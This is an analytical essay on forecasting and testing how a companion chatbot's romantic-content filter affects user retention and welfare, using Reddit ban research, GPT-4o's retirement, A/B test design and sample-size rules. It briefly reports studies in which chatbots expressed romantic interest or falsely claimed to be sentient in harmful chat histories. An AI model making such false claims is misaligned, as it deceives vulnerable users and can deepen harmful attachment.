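Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a Delaware court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Attorneys general from 42 states had tried to block the sale over concerns about children's data. The price is no better a measure of user retention than the bankruptcy, because a buyer also has to consider running costs and legal risk.

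### Loud protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that the volume of complaints can be a poor measure of how many people are affected. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI changed the model rather than adding a filter, but users reported a similar loss of a familiar companion.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most use had moved to GPT-5.2. The protesters were also few. The 1,482 English posts that Lai studied from nine days in August 2025 came from 381 accounts. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in many languages over eight months from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts per account.

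Even 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000 people, about 16 times the number of accounts in Wu's data. We can't conclude that nobody else cared just because the same few thousand people spoke up repeatedly.

The 0.1% figure also understates interest among people who could choose GPT-4o, because the model had come back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If 5% of all users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. By January 2026, users had also had almost six months to get used to a different default model. Since September, ChatGPT had sometimes switched to another model during emotional conversations even when the user had selected GPT-4o, which gave people who liked it less reason to keep selecting it.

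Neither figure measures retention. OpenAI counted people who chose GPT-4o, so the count leaves out both users who switched to GPT-5.2 within ChatGPT and users who had already quit ChatGPT in anger.

Wu found that only 2.3% of the posts with interpretable text were mainly about alternatives. This is weak evidence that few people moved to a rival, because someone who has done so has less reason to keep posting under a hashtag that asks for GPT-4o back. In 28% of the posts that included a reason for keeping the model, users complained that nothing else was equivalent, so a lack of good substitutes may have kept some unhappy users from leaving.

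ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). That period runs almost exactly from GPT-4o's first removal to its final one. But Gemini, which Google builds into Android and its search engine, gained the most, and ChatGPT's share can fall because a rival attracts new users, even if ChatGPT loses none of its own.

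## How to forecast a filter's effect and test the forecast

An operator can write down a forecast with every assumption stated, then check it against a randomised test. It can learn more about its own users this way than from a rival's market share or bankruptcy, which are weak evidence about them. The examples below use an invented app that has 1,000,000 monthly users and plans to block romantic and sexual replies.

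### Three forecasts from the same research

The best-known figure from Cima and colleagues is that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit after the 2020 bans. The crudest forecast applies that rate to everyone on the app, which gives 156,000 departures. This total includes people who would have left anyway, and it assumes that every user lost a community.

Net attrition is a better starting point. It was 3.6 and 10.7 percentage points for the 2015 bans, so a reasonable round range is 4% to 10%, or 40,000 to 100,000 departures among a million users. But most users may never see a blocked reply. If only 20% of users want the replies that the filter would block, the same rates apply to 200,000 people.

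| Forecast | Rate | Applied to | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 15.6% | 1,000,000 users | 156,000 |
| Net attrition | 4% to 10% | 1,000,000 users | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| Net attrition among exposed users | 4% to 10% | 200,000 users | 8,000 to 20,000 |

The naive forecast is almost 20 times the lowest, although both come from research on Reddit bans. The third forecast is the most defensible, but it still assumes that losing some replies drives people away as often as losing a community does. Attrition could also exceed 10%, since net attrition among regular commenters after the 2020 bans was about 9 to 14 percentage points.

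The 20% is also a guess, but the company can measure the actual figure. It can run the filter on recent chats without blocking anything, then count the users whose replies the filter would have blocked.

### Adding false blocks and relief

The third forecast leaves out two other groups whose conversations the filter changes: people whose harmless chats it interrupts, and people who were receiving romantic replies they did not want. A simple formula includes them:

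**Net loss = (S × a) + (W × b) − (R × c)**

- S is the number of users who want the blocked replies, and a is the share of them who leave because of the filter.
- W is the number of other users whose harmless chats the filter wrongly blocks, and b is the share of them who leave because of it.
- R is the number of users who were receiving unwanted replies, and c is the share of them who would have left but now stay.

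All the shares must cover the same period, such as 30 days, and each user should belong to only one group. The values below are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes with each input.

| Scenario | Lost because they wanted the replies | Lost to false blocks | Kept by relief | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200,000 × 7% = 14,000 | 100,000 × 2% = 2,000 | 100,000 × 5% = 5,000 | 11,000 |
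| Filter makes more mistakes | 14,000 | 400,000 × 2% = 8,000 | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| Stronger reaction | 200,000 × 30% = 60,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 57,000 |
| Fewer users want the replies | 50,000 × 7% = 3,500 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Fewer want them and more are relieved | 3,500 | 2,000 | 200,000 × 5% = 10,000 | −4,500 (a gain) |

In the starting case, 5,000 users stay because of relief and 2,000 leave because of false blocks. The filter therefore gains users overall only if fewer than 3,000 people leave because they miss the blocked replies. That would happen if a were below 1.5%, or if a stayed at 7% but fewer than about 43,000 users wanted the replies.

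Nobody has published a, b or c for a companion app. Relief seems plausible, because Chai's chatbot kept more users with a moderation layer than without one. Irvine and colleagues trained scoring models on the star ratings that Chai's users gave to replies. Selecting replies likely to get at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while selecting only for four-star replies lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Avoiding bad replies may therefore matter more than finding excellent ones, although conversation length is a poor guide to retention.

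*RAW* uses public logs from 15 chatbot models to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These figures are for people leaving a conversation, not an app, and many of the users were enthusiasts trying out models, so the figures may not predict how many users would leave a filtered companion chatbot.

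The results show why a company needs its own data. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky requests. Continuing the conversation is not always a good sign either, because in one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

### Why a chatbot company can run a fair test

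The company can measure the filter's effect by randomly choosing which users get it and comparing how many in each group stay. This works because filtering one person's replies in one-to-one chat leaves everyone else's conversations as they were. Reddit could not have measured a ban's effect by closing a community to a random half of its members, because the other half would have lost people to talk to. Statisticians call this spillover, and it would have made the comparison misleading.

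Spillover is small in private chat, but not always zero. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most online tests of machine learning models break the no-spillover assumption, even when users have no contact with each other. In a companion app, this could happen if the company retrained one shared model on chats from both groups during the test. The filtered users' tamer conversations would then gradually change the unfiltered group's chatbot. Keeping the model fixed during the test prevents this.

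Users can also discuss the filter on a forum, and a character's creator may quit after being filtered, which affects everyone who chats with that character. The company can ask users whether they had heard about the filter and check whether creators' departures changed what the unfiltered group could use.

*RAW* points out that an app that rents its model from another company cannot test that model's refusals this way, because it doesn't control them and switching models would also change the chatbot's style, speed, cost and ability. The app can test an output filter this way because it adds the filter separately and can turn it on for only some users.

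### Choosing the groups

The simplest test compares filtered users with unfiltered ones, but a company should leave a group unfiltered only where that is safe and lawful. It should not turn off protection against self-harm content to create a control group, or protection against romantic chat with children once California's new rules apply in July 2027. An unfiltered group is easier to justify for lawful romantic role-play between an adult and a chatbot.

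If leaving one group unfiltered is unacceptable, the company can compare versions of the filter. One group might receive flat refusals, while in another the character stays in role and steers the scene elsewhere. People in *Let Them Down Easy!* disliked flat refusals most, which is a reason to try this. The test measures only the difference between the two filters, so if both drive away the same number of users, the result will be zero even if many leave.

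It also helps to include a group of users for whom the filter checks the chatbot's replies but never blocks any. These users experience any delay the filter adds. Comparing them with the filtered group isolates the effect of blocking, and comparing them with a group that has no filter isolates the effect of the delay.

The company should use chats from before the test to identify exposed users and calculate the share of each person's use that the filter would have blocked. If it waits until the filter is running, some people will already have stopped asking for romance or left, and the exposed users in the two groups will no longer be comparable.

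The test should report new and existing users separately, because only existing users have an unfiltered companion to miss. For new users, Irvine and colleagues measure retention by whether the person used the app on the thirtieth day, counting from the first conversation. For existing users, the count should start on the day the filter reaches their group. Checking a single day would count many people who chat twice a week as having left, so activity at any time in the final week may be a better measure for them.

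Heavy users also deserve a separate analysis. Tessa and colleagues found that their model predicted departures from Reddit less accurately for very active people than for those who posted little. If the same is true of companion users, a forecast will be less reliable for heavy users than for light ones.

### How long the test should last

A 30-day test is a useful first check, but it may be too short to show a filter's full effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts said that changes to how social media ranks content can take about a month to show half of their long-term effect on daily active users. If a filter's effect followed the same pattern, with half of the remaining effect appearing each month, a test would show half of the effect after one month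 and seven-eighths after three.

An early result usually has the right direction. At Netflix, the decision suggested by two weeks of data matched the one suggested by two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, and a filter may be such a change:

- YouTube ranked videos lower if it considered them trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.
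- Facebook removed some of the quality checks from the ranking of one group's posts. After a month, the group viewed about 0.4% more content. After two years, it was less active than other users.

In both cases, poorer content held people's attention at first but seems to have put them off later. A filter that removes unwanted sexual advances could therefore reduce use at first and improve retention later. This is less likely among people who came for romance, because they do not regard the blocked replies as poor content.

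Users who have decided to leave may still count as subscribers until their subscriptions come up for renewal. The company should therefore check retention at 30 and 90 days, and keep a smaller comparison running past the main renewal dates if it can do so safely. It should also keep the filter's rules the same throughout or record every change, because otherwise the result will mix the effects of different filters.

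Short tests can also miss infrequent users, as Sigerson and colleagues warn. If the company includes only people who open the app in the first week, it will learn mainly about its most active users. It can avoid this by assigning everyone who was active in the previous three months to a test group, although people who never return won't see the filter and so can't react to it.

### Finding out who moved to a rival

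The app's logs cannot show who now uses a competitor, so the company needs to survey people about which other chatbots they have used in the past week. The survey should include people who stayed and people who left, in both the filtered and unfiltered groups, because only the difference between the groups is evidence that the filter caused people to move.

Many people will not answer a follow-up survey. Zhang and colleagues heard back from only 37% of the Character.AI users who took their first survey. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment site, so the researchers could not contact them. People who had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to complete the second survey. A company can do better by getting users' permission before the test to email them, and by offering everyone the same payment. It should still report how many people answered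 in each group, because users angered by the filter may ignore the survey.

### How many users the test needs

A small test can easily miss a real loss. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a widely used rule for the number of users in each group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as retention, it becomes:

**Users per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

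Here p is normal retention and d is the smallest change the company wants to detect, both written as decimals. The rule gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size and a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none.

Suppose 10% of new users normally remain after 30 days. To detect a one-point change, to 9% or 11%, the company needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01², or about 14,400 users per group. A half-point change requires about 57,600 per group. Halving the change quadruples the number of users needed because the formula divides by d².

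| Normal 30-day retention | Users per group for a one-point change | Users per group for a half-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,400 | 57,600 |
| 30% | 33,600 | 134,400 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 160,000 |

Chai's moderation layer raised retention by about 5% in relative terms. On an app that normally keeps 10% of new users, that would be half a percentage point. Irvine and colleagues used at least 10,000 new users per group in their retention tests, which would probably be too few to detect such a small change. Detecting it would take two groups of 57,600, or 115,200 new users in total, which even a popular app might need months to recruit.

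A test limited to exposed users needs far fewer people. Suppose that, of the app's long-standing users, half normally remain active and a fifth are exposed, and that the filter lowers retention among exposed users by five percentage points. Retention across all users then falls by only one point, and a test needs 40,000 people per group to detect the change. A test of only exposed users needs 1,600 per group. The company still needs a larger test of everyone else to measure false blocks and relief.

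The simple rule works because each user is counted once, as stayed or left. It does not work if the company measures outcomes by session, such as the share of chats that end after a refusal, because one person's sessions tend to resemble one another. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, treating sessions as independent gave a sample size of 1,440, while the correct method gave nearly 4,000. They also describe a real test that needed four weeks, not the one week calculated with the simple rule.

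### Checking each part of the forecast

The company should write down a separate forecast for each part of the formula before it sees any results, because the total could be right by accident. In the starting case, the forecast was 14,000 users lost because they wanted the replies, 2,000 lost to false blocks and 5,000 kept by relief. If the true figures were 24,000, 2,000 and 15,000, the net loss would still be 11,000, but the forecasts for two of the three groups would each be off by 10,000 users.

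The test can then show whether the Reddit figures were useful. They implied that 4% to 10% of the people who wanted the blocked replies would leave because of the filter. With 10,000 of these users in each group and normal retention of 50%, the margin of error on the measured loss would be about 1.4 percentage points. A loss of 20 points would clearly contradict the forecast. A loss of seven points would support it for this app and filter, but would not show that the 4% to 10% range applies to others.

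### What outsiders can find out

Researchers, journalists and regulators usually cannot assign users to groups, but they can compare people whom a filter reaches at different times. Suppose an app adds a filter in one country in March and in another in June. Between February and April, active users fall by 12% in the first country and 5% in the second. If the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the filter caused a fall of about seven percentage points. This is the difference-in-differences method, which *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* applied to Reddit.

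The June launch provides a second check. If the second country then shows no similar drop, something else probably caused the drop in the first. Outsiders should also compare the two countries' trends over several months before March, since the method fails if they already differed.

Character.AI's staged restriction of teenagers offered a similar opportunity. Fortune (2025) reported that their two-hour daily limit would shrink over several weeks before they lost open-ended chat. Daily figures for teenagers and adults could have shown whether use fell at each step and whether teenagers left or just spent less time on the app, but no such figures are public.

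Traffic estimates are a weak substitute. Sherwood News reports Similarweb's estimate that Character.AI's website averaged 1.7 million unique US visitors a month from August to October 2025, but that count leaves out people who used only the mobile app. Even with an accurate count of all users, ordinary monthly changes could hide a small effect, such as the starting case's loss of 11,000 people, or 1.1% of the invented app's users.

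Court papers can contain figures that a company would not otherwise publish, but lawyers don't write them to measure a filter's effect. In a bankruptcy application quoted by Bot Mutiny, Character.AI says it has "a large and engaged user base", which doesn't show how many people stayed after a restriction. Internal test results would be far more useful. The one-month figure from Facebook's test of weaker quality checks comes from an internal document now in a public archive. A regulator investigating a companion app could ask for the same kind of record, broken down by date, age group and filter version.

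Outsiders can also ask users to donate their chats and apply the method in *RAW*, which costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The method works only if the chatbot answers some requests and refuses similar ones. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few answered ones for a precise comparison. A strict and consistent filter would cause the same problem, so the method may fail on the filters that outsiders most want to examine.

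### When losing users is not a loss

Managers can learn about their business from a retention forecast, but not whether the filter helps or harms people. Retention falls by the same amount whether a user who leaves has lost a valued source of comfort or broken a habit that was making them unhappy.

Long conversations don't reliably indicate that users benefit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined harmful chat histories, some containing tens of thousands of messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to be longer when chatbots falsely claimed to be sentient. People who are already attached may write more messages of all kinds, including romantic ones, so the romantic messages did not necessarily prolong the chats. Still, filtering chatbots' romantic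 replies and claims of sentience could reduce use among people for whom long conversations are part of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who kept up more intensive use over about a year had lower well-being, which they attributed mainly to spending less time with other people in person. The link through in-person contact was weak, about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of intensity. The study measured chatbot use, contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots after they began seeing less of their friends. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engagement should not be the main goal in designing companions.

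The evidence on light use is more reassuring. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had no overall effect on users' social health or relationships. But the participants were paid, and probably few resembled someone who spends every evening with a companion they chose. The trial is therefore good evidence that brief use does not usually damage relationships, but weak evidence about heavy users.

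A filter test should measure welfare separately from retention. The company can ask both groups about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people, and ask those who left whether they are glad they did. The survey should include people who moved to a rival, because they may be worse off than before. *RAW* similarly argues that a company should weigh the users it loses through refusals against the harm those refusals prevent.

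Research on bans often judges departures differently because it is mainly concerned with harm to other people. If a hostile member leaves Reddit, the people still there see fewer hostile posts. Cima and colleagues report the 15.6% who left alongside a 6.6% average fall in toxicity among those who stayed. A platform trying to reduce abuse could count both as success. Tessa and colleagues studied departures after the same bans but treated them as a cost, since losing users reduces a platform's revenue.

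In companion chat, the person most at risk is usually the user, so neither view fully applies. When a hostile member leaves Reddit, the people who remain are safer, even if that member causes trouble elsewhere. But when a vulnerable user leaves a filtered companion for an unfiltered one, no one left on the original app is safer, and the user may be in more danger.
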